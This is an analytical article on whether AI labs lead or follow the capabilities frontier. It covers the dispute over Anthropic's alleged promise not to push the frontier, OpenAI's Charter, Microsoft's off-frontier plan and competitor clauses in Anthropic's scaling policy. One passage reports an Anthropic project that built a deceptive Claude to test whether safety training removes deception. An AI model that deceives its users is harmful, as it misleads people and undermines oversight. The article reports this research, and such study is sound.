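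Some employees later conceded a bit more than Hubinger had, according to an account a critic published in 2025. At a social event, apparently in 2024, several of them said that not advancing the frontier had never been an explicit commitment. They allowed that it might have been one of Anthropic's de facto priorities, something the company was "generally trying to do a couple years ago", which would mean that Anthropic once aimed to hold back and later stopped.

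The simplest explanation is that Anthropic changed its plan in response to ChatGPT. One reader of the public record suggested that Anthropic had intended to stay at the frontier without pushing it much, but gave this up in late 2022 or early 2023. In his interview with Patel, Amodei describes holding back before the field accelerated and keeping up afterward, which fits this explanation.

Anthropic's defenders thought that the company had made its position clear in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, since the policy allowed it to build a leading model as long as the safeguards were adequate. Gwern partly accepted this and concluded that a more careful reading would have been wise. Others replied that the policy was equally compatible with staying behind, because a lab can limit its scaling to what is safe and also decline to lead. Someone who already believed that Anthropic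 would hold back had no reason to take the policy as an announcement that it wouldn't.

### The case that Anthropic meant to stay at the frontier

One reader of Amodei's public interviews thought he had said "on" the frontier and people had heard "behind" it. His wording supports this. In 2022 he wanted models "reasonably close to state of the art", and in 2023 he talked about staying "on the frontier". The March 2023 essay warns against falling far behind and never recommends being second. Someone with only these texts could reasonably have expected Anthropic to match GPT-4 about a year after its release, which is roughly what Claude 3 did.

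This reading's great advantage is that it takes published words at face value. It also removes most of the conflict with the pitch deck, because a company trying to stay at the frontier can tell investors that the leaders of 2025 and 2026 will be hard to catch. The deck still goes further than the interviews, since being too far ahead to catch is a more ambitious aim than staying level with rivals.

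A lab can be "at the frontier" without "pushing it" if matching the best existing model counts as being at the frontier. It could do this by releasing each model only after a rival was selling an equally good one. Amodei's remark about model size is close to such a rule, but he applied it to building models, not to their scores. Anthropic has not published Opus's training compute, so outsiders cannot check whether it was "way bigger" than the competition.

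Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back in 2022 is hard to reconcile with this reading. If the company had only wanted to stay at the frontier, it could have released Claude as soon as the model was ready. Instead, it waited until other public models had come closer, and said the smaller gap made deployment acceptable. This is how a company trying not to be first would behave, so people who knew about the decision had some reason to expect Anthropic to do the same again.

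### The case that Anthropic let people believe in a promise

A speaker makes a commitment by what they say, and it gives someone a right to expect a certain action. An impression is a belief that the listener forms, perhaps from hints, tone or a single past decision. Someone who leaves a false impression has broken no promise, but they may still have done wrong if they knew about it, profited from it and kept quiet.

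A participant in the discussion of *Anthropic AI made the right call* described three possibilities. Anthropic's staff might have actively spread the idea that they wouldn't push the frontier. They might have known many people believed it and not corrected them because the belief suited the company. Or they might have heard it once or twice and never realised it mattered. The first would be plainly dishonest. The third raises the question of how hard a company must look for misunderstandings about itself.

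Such a belief would clearly help Anthropic, because engineers worried about AI risk would rather work for a company that isn't racing, and investors with the same worries would rather fund one. Gwern had sometimes shared ideas with Anthropic, but after the launch planned to stop for a while. The evidence that the company knew about the belief is weaker. If Moskovitz and Gwern describe their conversations with Amodei accurately, two careful listeners drew the same conclusion from what he said. But he may not have realized how firmly they believed it, and Hubinger's account suggests that some staff hardly knew of the idea.

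Sceptics noted that many of the accusations rested on words like "implied" and "insinuated". They suspected that the AI safety community had wanted to believe in a lab that would hold back, and had read the promise into vague remarks. One argued that pressing a company to explain itself on such thin evidence would also discourage it from being open in future. Critics replied that Moskovitz and Gwern are very different people, and that many others had formed the same belief over several years. They argued that random misunderstandings would not all have favoured Anthropic, as these did.

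That argument is good but not decisive, because the listeners had similar hopes and talked to one another, so a shared bias could produce the same pattern.

Anthropic could easily have eased the dispute after the launch. One critic would have been "much less unhappy", though perhaps still not happy, if the company had said that spoken assurances from employees, including the chief executive, don't bind it unless it publishes them on its website. Even a participant who defended the company's honesty was disappointed that it had not clarified its commitments after the launch. In mid-2024 the company reportedly told the person who had asked that no such policy existed. That reply settled what the policy was by then, but not what Amodei had told people two years earlier.

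In late 2025, a critic of Anthropic reported that Nishad Singh, a former executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had the same impression as Moskovitz. FTX had bought $500 million of non-voting shares in Anthropic. The critic also wrote that Anthropic's leaders had made the promise to many others, including people considering jobs there, and that some of those people now felt Amodei had broken it. Singh would be a third investor or adviser with the same understanding, but his account is second-hand, and the critic did not name the others.

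The critic who described the social event also listed explanations that Anthropic's employees should consider. Moskovitz and Gwern might have read too much into what Amodei said, or he might have put it badly. He might have meant it and later changed his mind. He might have chosen words to reassure an important backer without committing himself, lied outright, or been confused about his own plans. The critic thought that even an innocent miscommunication would be serious in someone raising huge sums to build a dangerous technology, and that most of the other explanations were a reason to discount Amodei's later reassurances too.

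The record does not establish which of these explanations is correct. Deliberate vagueness could explain both the private accounts and the pitch deck, but so could a sincere plan that Amodei described too firmly and later abandoned. Deciding between them would require evidence of what he intended in 2022, such as notes or messages from the time.

### The case that nobody should have believed it

A later commenter in the same discussion found the idea implausible. The commenter argued that very few individuals could keep a promise never to advance the state of the art in their own field, and that practically no company with hundreds of staff and billions of dollars of investment could. The commenter thought it made little difference whether Amodei had made such a promise or meant it, and said that people who believed it should check what else they had accepted from others only because they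 wanted it to be true. Another commenter suggested reading any lab's commitment as a current plan that the lab will drop if it becomes hard or costly, unless someone could sue or fine the lab for breaking it.

Investors would seem to have the most reason to reject such a promise, since they would be funding a product that is never the best. Gwern thought the policy and the pitch deck could still be consistent. In Gwern's scenario, Anthropic and one rival both hold stronger models in reserve. If a newcomer spends $10 billion to overtake them, they cut their prices or release the stronger models, and the newcomer ends up third. Anthropic could then be uncatchable even though its public model was always second best. Others replied that "anyone" in the deck most naturally includes OpenAI, and that a pitch for billions of dollars was unlikely to contain a private promise to sell an inferior product.

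OpenAI is a partial counterexample, because it raised enormous sums after telling investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". Anthropic also began in 2021, before anyone knew how much money ChatGPT would bring into the industry. A promise to hold back would have cost much less then, and several early supporters found it believable.

Anthropic had also once accepted a real commercial cost. In February 2026 Amodei told the investor Nikhil Kamath that the company had held back an early Claude before ChatGPT because it feared starting an arms race. He called the decision "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026). He was recalling it almost four years later, and he has an interest in how the story sounds. His account puts more weight on the race than the 2023 essay does, where Anthropic mentioned safety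 research first, but the two are compatible and both agree with Gwern's about the motive.

So Anthropic was able to hold back while the market was small, but its later conduct, under heavier pressure, supports the sceptics. It released Claude 3 as a frontier model in 2024, and in 2026 it dropped a written pledge to pause development unilaterally.

The sceptical reading is useful for deciding whom to rely on, but it doesn't establish what Amodei said. A promise still counts as one if it is unrealistic, and the person making it is better placed than the listener to know whether they can keep it. The reading bears on the dispute mainly in an indirect way, because the less plausible it is that a chief executive would make such a promise, the more likely it is that Moskovitz and Gwern heard Amodei describe a plan and later remembered it as a rule.

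## Reasons labs give for leading or for following

By the time Anthropic released Claude 3, it was arguing publicly that a lab has to be at the frontier to steer AI towards good outcomes. OpenAI had made a similar argument in 2018. In 2025, Microsoft made the plainest case for staying behind, on financial grounds.

### The OpenAI Charter

OpenAI's 2018 Charter sets out principles for pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under the heading "Technical leadership", it states that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how AGI affects society. OpenAI thought that policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

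Both OpenAI and Anthropic have since added the more practical reason that safety research needs strong models. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* credits the company's best safety work to "working with our most capable models". In July 2023, Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described an Anthropic project to build a version of Claude that would deceive its users and test whether ordinary safety training would remove the deception. The project needed a model capable of deceiving people. But Anthropic's best public model was weaker than GPT-4 at the time, so the project shows only that a lab needs a strong model, not that it needs the strongest one.

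In the Charter, OpenAI also promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

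That standard would cover a rival with a 60% chance of building AGI within two years but not one with a 40% chance. There is no agreed way to estimate such chances, and the Charter names no outside judge of whether a rival shares OpenAI's values. The promise also applies only if the other project gets close before OpenAI does, and a lab that stays on the cutting edge, as the Charter requires, would seldom be that far behind.

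In April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five principles for OpenAI, and this promise was not among them. Altman instead expected that OpenAI would sometimes need to collaborate temporarily with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further with its own models. Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Altman promised to be transparent about when, how and why the company's principles change, but he didn't mention the old clause, so it is unclear whether OpenAI still considers itself bound by it.

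### Anthropic's race to the top

Anthropic's argument for leading depends on how other labs respond. The company calls its strategy the "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains that this means showing that responsible practices are possible and using "market-like forces" to get the rest of the industry to adopt them. He distinguishes this from hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

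Amodei's main example is hiring. If an engineer picks Anthropic over two other companies because of a safety practice, he asks the engineer to tell both companies why. Once a few people have done this, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and the press sometimes have the same effect. Anthropic also publishes safety methods that rivals can copy, and risk analyses meant to help the public oversee the industry.

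None of this obviously requires Anthropic to be first. In October 2026, Amodei gave his reason for wanting to lead when he replied to Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI. Calvin had listed nine things Anthropic had recently done that made him wonder what kind of company it was. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces the list, which includes compute deals worth $500 billion, a team designing custom chips, heavy spending on speeding up the company's own AI research, and an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place".

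Amodei replied that much of the list followed from the race to the top. He wrote that the forces behind that race are "hugely more effective if the company practicing them is at the frontier". He conceded that Anthropic could have handled the last three items better, including the second-place comment.

Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reported him as saying that the strategy works only at the frontier. His own phrase, "hugely more effective", is weaker because it allows that the strategy could work elsewhere too. In November he weakened the claim further by adding a footnote to correct what he called a common assumption. He wrote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, but "it just doesn't work quite as powerfully".

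If safety work were impossible from second place, Anthropic could justify leading despite almost any harm that caused. If second place is nearly as good, the only benefit of leading is the extra influence. For example, if rivals would copy ten of Anthropic's practices if it led and eight if it came second, Anthropic would have to weigh the two additional practices against whatever harm its lead does.

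Amodei accepts that leading does some harm. He writes that it lets Anthropic pull others upward with more force, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He calls this a real tension and believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall. He doesn't estimate the size of either effect.

Some of Anthropic's practices have spread. Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI then made the same promise, though Mowshowitz thinks neither lab has fully kept it. Amodei's reply to Calvin describes two practices that did not spread. Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons are so strict that they block some legitimate research, and competitors sometimes advertise their own models as more permissive. Anthropic also refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control, and as far as Amodei knew, no other frontier company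 had followed. He offered both practices, along with Anthropic's delay of Mythos, as proof that the company accepts commercial costs for safety. They are good evidence of that, but they also suggest that competition discourages labs from copying a practice that drives customers to rivals.

Anthropic's second reason for keeping up concerns who would lead in its place. When it revised its safety framework in February 2026, it argued that if careful developers paused, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research, according to the passage quoted in Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge*. This is a stronger argument against stopping than against coming second. If Anthropic fell a few months behind, the next lab would set the pace, and that lab might be OpenAI or Google rather than the least careful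 developer.

### Microsoft's off-frontier plan

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, described the opposite strategy to CNBC in April 2025. He said Microsoft would build its own models "three or six months behind" the best ones, NBC San Diego reported. He called this "off-frontier" and said the aim was "to really play a very tight second".

His reasons were about cost: he said it is cheaper to give a specific answer after waiting for labs at the frontier to go first. Windows Central's *Microsoft AI boss confirms development of "off-frontier" AI models* also quotes him as saying that building the best model in the world first is "very, very expensive" and would cause unnecessary duplication. A company that waits can concentrate on the uses its customers care about.

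Waiting could save a lab a lot of compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a middle estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability fivefold a year. If that is right, a lab that waited three months would need about a third less compute to match today's best model, and one that waited six months would need about 55% less. The follower would also avoid paying for some of the failed experiments. These savings depend on the leader's new methods reaching the follower, which is less likely when labs stop publishing them.

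Waiting also costs labs sales, because customers want new models. Such models recently brought in most of Anthropic's revenue, and a company that sold only models six months behind the best could lose most of those sales.

Microsoft didn't face this problem, because it could sell OpenAI's models. OODA Loop's *Microsoft AI chief Suleyman sees advantage in building models* notes that the company had repeatedly put OpenAI's latest systems into Bing, Windows and other products. Suleyman expected the partnership to last until at least 2030. Only the models Microsoft built itself would be behind, so its customers could still get the best ones through it. Microsoft had also helped fund progress at the frontier by investing in OpenAI since 2019 and supplying it with cloud computing, so its decision to follow did little to slow the field.

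Microsoft was also not entirely free to choose. In the 2019 agreement, it agreed not to compete with OpenAI to build machines that do knowledge work better than any person, according to Mint's *Microsoft is on a new AI journey after reworked OpenAI deal*. *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) describes clear limits on what Suleyman could do when he arrived in 2024. He presented the off-frontier approach as a sensible use of money, and it may well have been, but it also suited a company whose contract restricted what it could build.

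#### The change of plan

Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their agreement in October 2025. Microsoft took a 27% stake in OpenAI, worth about $135 billion, and kept access to OpenAI's intellectual property through 2032. It also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, according to The News International's *Mustafa Suleyman says Microsoft is building its own AI superintelligence*. In November, Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman announced a team to build superintelligence.

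In April 2025 he had said that "maybe we don't develop the absolute frontier". In February 2026 he told the *Financial Times* that Microsoft had to develop its own models "which are at the absolute frontier", and called this a mission of "true self-sufficiency". He had already called self-sufficiency "mission-critical" in the interview about being off-frontier, but at that time he was thinking in periods of five to ten years.

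Microsoft didn't reach the frontier immediately. When it released several models in April 2026, Suleyman described them as "mid-class" and blamed a shortage of computing power inside the company. Microsoft had been dividing its data centres between cloud customers and its own research. In January its finance chief, Amy Hood, had said that cloud sales would have been higher if Microsoft had not kept some capacity for itself. Its shares fell 10% the next day, so investors evidently saw a cost in trying to catch up, too.

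In June, before releasing a family of updated models, Suleyman told Semafor that Microsoft was "neck and neck" with the best models of a few months earlier. Taken literally, this puts Microsoft a few months behind, about where the off-frontier plan would have put it. He had presented that distance as the strategy in 2025, but now he presented it as a sign of progress and said Microsoft had the resources to catch up. He rejected the view that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were too far ahead to catch. Anthropic had predicted in its pitch deck that the leaders of 2025 and 2026 would have such a lead.

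Suleyman still wanted to save money, and said Microsoft could be the lowest-cost company on the frontier by designing its models and chips to work together. But he refused to let Microsoft train models on the outputs of other companies' models, which is one of the cheapest ways to follow the frontier. In an August interview with Foley (2026) in *Microsoft 2.5*, Ali Farhadi, who leads the superintelligence team, also described building Microsoft's own frontier models as part of a long-term mission of self-sufficiency.

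#### A business plan

Suleyman's 2025 statement gave a distance in months, which made it more specific than anything Anthropic is known to have said about holding back. Yet it was not a promise, because he called it "our strategy", addressed it to nobody in particular and did not say how long Microsoft would keep to it. The reasons he gave were cost, focus and duplication, not the danger of a race. Mint and The News International report the change as a step towards independence from OpenAI, and neither treats it as a breach of trust.

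An outsider who sees only that a lab is three months behind can't tell whether it is following to save money or to avoid a race, because it could release the same models on the same dates for either reason. According to Gwern, Anthropic once planned to follow in order to avoid a race. If leading became profitable, a lab that had followed to save money would no longer have a reason to hold back, while a lab that wanted to avoid a race still would, though perhaps with less willpower to do so.

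### Objections to the case for leading

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published the statement "MisAnthropic". It alleges that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself, "yet races to build it first". It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company", as The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reported. More than 1,000 people eventually signed it.

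The central charge concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human help. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* argues that Anthropic has pushed this further than any other company by concentrating on coding. The newsletter also quotes Anthropic's claim that its faster development is "strengthening our leadership position". In its securities filing, Anthropic described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps build the next, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*

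Those quotations are damaging because they show Anthropic describing the same thing as an advantage to investors and a danger to the public. They are consistent with METR's finding that the company's development has sped up. The claim that Anthropic has gone further than everyone else is less well supported, because the newsletter gives no comparable figures for OpenAI or Google.

The signers also disagree about whether to slow AI down or speed it up, and they include a co-founder of xAI, which competes with Anthropic. So the statement is not a shared argument that Anthropic should take second place.

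Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National. Amodei answers part of the criticism in his essay, published twelve days after the statement. He agrees that the world should prevent full recursive self-improvement, and he proposes a legal speed limit for all developers. He still thinks stopping or pausing is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. That is a reason to want rules that bind everyone, but someone could accept it and still ask why Anthropic has to be ahead until such rules exist.

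Other critics have questioned that gap. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the commercial race it warns about. Karpf doesn't think Amodei should decide how fast everyone goes, even if he is sincere. Olson, in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*, calls the company's reasoning circular. Anthropic had argued in June that slowing down could make everyone less safe if it "lets the least cautious actors catch up". Olson asks why an explosion of machine intelligence would be any safer if it started at Anthropic.

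One argument for leading is that a careful lab might use its lead for safety. With a six-month lead, it could stop for four months to test a dangerous model and still be ahead. The argument works only if the lab would actually stop, and a lead of a few weeks would leave little time for testing. AP's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* reports that Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September and said that both companies cared more about beating each other than about safety. His view deserves some weight because he worked at both, but it is one person's judgement. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to put safety before speed when the two conflict.

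#### Two races at once

Mowshowitz made a more precise objection in his December review of Amodei's essay. He argued that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can also race to the top, and that it draws other labs into both races. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how high "the top" is.

If good safeguards and careful work can make AI safe, raising every lab to Anthropic's standard could be worth losing some time. If the problem is much harder, all the labs would reach advanced AI sooner, with better safeguards that still don't work. Amodei takes the first view. He thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI can't be built safely. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's standard is badly inadequate, and sees no explanation of why Amodei is confident or how Amodei would find out he was wrong. They disagree about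 how hard a technical problem is, so counting the safety practices that other labs have copied won't settle the disagreement.

Mowshowitz also objects that a lab doesn't need to be alone in first place to run the race to the top, and this objection applies however hard safety is. Amodei admits that a lab can run the race from behind, and Mowshowitz adds that joint first place would also work. Anthropic is now in joint first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index. To justify taking a clear lead over OpenAI, it would have to show that the lead would bring more influence. The hiring story isn't evidence of this, because engineers can prefer a company for its safety practices whether its best model is first or second.

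Mowshowitz also has a smaller doubt about the hiring story. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its safety practices, even if they chose the job for the salary. The companies they turned down could then overestimate how much those practices matter in hiring. He still thinks the effects are usually good.

### Whether an equal rival slows the leader

Some people think that catching up with a leader can slow it down. *Anthropic AI made the right call*, a forum post defending Claude 3, argues that this can happen by reducing investment. If only OpenAI has the best version of an important technology, it can charge high prices, and investors will pay a lot for a share of the profits. If several labs have equally good models, investors don't know which will win and expect competition to reduce the profits. The post suggests that instead of giving X billion dollars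 to OpenAI, they might give X/3 billion each to OpenAI and Anthropic, which would cut OpenAI's budget by two thirds and the total for both labs by a third.

The part about profits has held up reasonably well, since OpenAI was still not making a profit in December 2025, when it had strong rivals on the market. The part about investment has not held up well. OpenAI closed a $122 billion funding round in the spring of 2026, when Google and Anthropic both had models about as good as its own, and Anthropic then raised $81.3 billion by going public. If the post's ratio were right, OpenAI could have raised about $366 billion in its spring round had no other lab matched its models, which is hard to believe, though nobody can rule it out.

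The post's mistake was probably to treat the size of the market as settled. Between 2024 and 2026, investors came to expect far more from AI, and competition for a much larger market can attract more total investment even if each company's share is uncertain. Microsoft, for example, decided to build its own frontier models despite three strong competitors.

The post also addresses the objection that having more labs at the same level makes it harder for them to agree to stop. It argues that no such agreement was likely anyway and that any pause would come from governments. That was a fair answer in 2024, but Karpf reports that by September 2026 Amodei had proposed slowing the field and both Altman and Elon Musk had responded favourably. So the number of companies that would have to agree now matters more than the post assumed.

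### Whether a new leader makes others speed up

The best-documented reaction to a new leader is OpenAI's "code red" of December 2025. Google had released Gemini 3 on 18 November, and it beat OpenAI's models on several benchmarks. Thirteen days later, Sam Altman sent staff a memo declaring the code red, the company's highest level of urgency, to improve ChatGPT. According to Jacobs in *Sam Altman orders "code red" for ChatGPT*, OpenAI had already been at "code orange".

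The memo shows that a rival's success can change a lab's priorities within weeks. Altman encouraged temporary transfers to the ChatGPT team and set up a daily call for the people responsible. According to Castanet's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman declares 'code red' to improve ChatGPT*, OpenAI put off advertising, shopping and health agents, and a personal assistant called Pulse to make room for this work.

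Altman's request is weaker evidence that Google's lead made AI more capable sooner. Most of the improvements he asked for were to ChatGPT as a product, such as its speed, reliability and personalisation, and making a chatbot faster doesn't advance the capabilities frontier. Altman also said that a new reasoning model, due out the following week, was ahead of Gemini in OpenAI's own tests. Training and testing such a model takes more than three weeks, so OpenAI must have begun it before Gemini 3 came out, though Google's launch could have brought the release forward.

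Altman also had commercial reasons to worry. Google's Gemini app had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October, before Gemini 3 was released. OpenAI had made financial commitments of more than $1 trillion and needed ChatGPT to keep growing. If Gemini 3 had set the same benchmark records but attracted no customers, Altman might not have sent the memo.

ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 set off a commercial boom and, by Amodei's account, an acceleration across the field. Anthropic had trained the first Claude months earlier but kept it in-house, and no similar reaction followed. Two cases can't prove much, and the companies differed in many ways, but together with the code red they suggest that rivals respond mainly to products that take users and investment from them. If so, a lab worried about races should care more about what it launches and advertises than about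 whether its best model is secretly first. Holding a model back still poses a problem, because the lab can use it to speed up its research.

Microsoft's change of plan is less useful as evidence because it came after a contract was loosened, and Suleyman attributed it to the need for independence from OpenAI, not to any particular rival's launch.

Amodei's admission that being ahead accelerates the field may be the most telling evidence, because he is well placed to know and runs a company that benefits from being ahead, so it would be convenient for him to deny it. But he doesn't say how large the effect is. The race to the top could easily be worth it if each new leader brings the next advance forward by a few days, but it would be much harder to justify if each did so by a few months.

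To measure the effect, researchers would need the labs' planned release dates and training budgets from before and after a rival's launch. They would also have to separate early releases from faster development. If OpenAI released a finished model two weeks early without changing its later plans, the public frontier would be two weeks ahead of schedule only until the next release. Moving chips and researchers from products to training could make each later model arrive sooner than planned, and the gain could grow with each model. The measures reported from Altman's memo don't include a change to OpenAI's training runs, so researchers can't tell from the code red whether OpenAI sped up development in this way.

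## Safety policies that change with a lab's position among competitors

OpenAI improvised its code red after Google's launch. Several labs have also set rules in advance for how a rival's conduct can change their own safety precautions. These competitor clauses are in the labs' safety frameworks, the published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what safeguards they then apply.

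### How a competitor clause works

A competitor clause changes a lab's duties when a certain condition is met, such as a rival having released a dangerous model or the lab itself being ahead. Somebody has to judge whether the condition is met, which usually means estimating what other labs can do. The lab may also have to disclose the change in its duties.

Some clauses loosen a lab's duties. Suppose a lab has promised strict safeguards against helping anyone build a biological weapon, and a rival then sells an equally capable model without such safeguards. The lab might argue that its safeguards no longer protect anyone, because an attacker can use the rival's model. This is an argument from marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what other models already pose. Other clauses tighten a lab's duties, for instance by requiring it to slow down when it is so far ahead that a delay would do it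 little harm.

The difference matters most when a lab can't tell what its rivals are doing. A lab that needs evidence about rivals before it may loosen its safeguards has to keep them in place, while a lab that needs such evidence before it has to slow down can carry on. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced a policy that could be loosened because of rivals' conduct with one that can be tightened because of it.

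### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was a set of if-then commitments under which a model that reached a certain capability had to have matching safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outran the safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

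Anthropic's pledge to pause applied whether it was ahead or behind, but it had an exception for reckless rivals. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, describes how that exception grew. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version of the policy, from October 2024, made the exception much easier to invoke. Anthropic might reduce its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent measures, and it would then also press the US government to act. An ordinary competitor with weaker safeguards could meet that condition, so by then the pledge to pause depended on what rivals did.

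The exception was in a footnote, and many people took the pledge as binding. One critic had been asking Anthropic's employees about the company's supposed promise not to push the frontier. He reported that they told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to abandon it. They contrasted the policy with any vague promises about capabilities and said he should hold Anthropic to the policy.

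Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, accepts that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. But he says a voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies, an idea he helped METR develop in 2023. METR's introduction to the idea had suggested escape clauses in case others rushed ahead. The critic replied that if the commitment had always depended on other companies, Anthropic could have written that directly. Karnofsky is right that the exception was in writing, but that doesn't help much if employees left it out when they explained the policy.

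### What replaced the pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to carry out its plans whatever others do, but says it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations unilaterally.

Anthropic's recommendations for the industry and its own plans differ most for AI that can automate research. It recommends that any developer at that level make a strong argument that even attackers backed by leading states could not use its models, or steal them, to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security research, keep central records of all critical development work, test its models' behaviour systematically and publish the findings. It could complete this plan and still be unable to make the argument it recommends.

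Anthropic did not lower its existing safeguards, and it still commits to at least the ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons that it has had in place since May 2025. But Williams and Freund point out that its approach to future safeguards has changed. Anthropic used to start from a high level of protection and could lower it if competitors did less, but it now starts from a lower level and adopts stronger measures only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead.

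### Appendix A, clause by clause

The conditions for those stronger measures are in Appendix A, "Commitments Related to Competitors". Anthropic first warns that the commitments are "necessarily high-level and limited", and that it will often lack the information to know whether one applies and have to use its best judgement. The appendix then lists three scenarios.

#### Anthropic in the lead

This scenario requires Anthropic to have developed a "highly capable" model, or be about to, and to have "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Version 3.0 defined a highly capable model as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

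If both conditions hold, Anthropic requires a strong argument, along the lines of its recommendations for the industry, that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

Whether Anthropic has a lead under this clause depends on whether a rival will soon reach the same fixed level of capability, not on who ranks first on an index. Anthropic could have the best model in the world by any measure and still have no obligations under the clause if that model is not highly capable. Anthropic doesn't say how many months "soon" covers or how long a lead must be to count as significant.

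The standards of proof also favour continuing development over delaying it. Anthropic needs clear evidence of what every competitor will not do, including with models still being trained in secret, before it starts a delay, but it can end one simply because it no longer believes its lead is significant. Even a delay that Anthropic takes seriously can't last longer than the lead. If it were six months ahead and considered anything under two months insignificant, it could delay for about four months while its rivals kept working, whether or not its safeguards were ready by then.

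#### Competitors with strong safety measures

The next clause applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic must then match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, as far as it can tell, and delay its own highly capable models until it does.

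The word "all" means that the clause does not apply if even one competitor is careless. If OpenAI and Google could both make the strong argument but a third company with an equally capable model could not, this clause would not require Anthropic to delay until it matched OpenAI and Google. The previous clause would not require a delay either, because competitors would already have such models. So neither delay clause covers a close race with at least one reckless participant, the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for rewriting the policy.

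#### General upleveling

The last clause doesn't depend on a lead or on a highly capable model. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguard is significantly better than its own, and it could adopt a similar one at comparable or lower cost, it will make "a significant effort" to reach that standard, but will "not necessarily" delay anything to do so. Williams and Freund consider this a valuable addition because it supports a race to the top. It is also the clause most likely to apply in an ordinary year, although under the cost condition Anthropic doesn't have to copy the most expensive precautions.

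Some press reports described a condition that isn't in the appendix. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. Under the appendix, the duty to delay does not apply if Anthropic lacks clear evidence that rivals are far from developing such a model, even if no rival has released one.

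### Who decides, and what Anthropic has to disclose

Anthropic itself decides whether a model is highly capable and whether the company has a significant lead. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, makes judgement calls about how to interpret the policy. The officer and the chief executive approve the Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months to explain the dangers of its models and why it is going ahead with them.

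Decisions that rest on competitors' behaviour get more scrutiny. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect a majority of the board, must approve the report. If Anthropic also considers the industry's absolute level of risk high, the report must compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected the decision. It must also describe what Anthropic did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

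This duty to disclose applies to the argument from marginal risk, not to Appendix A. Anthropic doesn't promise to announce it if it concludes that it is in the lead, or to publish its reasons if it concludes that it isn't. Outside review is required only when a report covers a highly capable model and is so heavily redacted that readers can't judge its conclusions.

### Changes from version 3.1 to version 3.4

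Anthropic published four more versions between April and July 2026. The three scenarios and the duties attached to them stayed the same, but the definition of "highly capable" changed, which affects when the two delay clauses apply.

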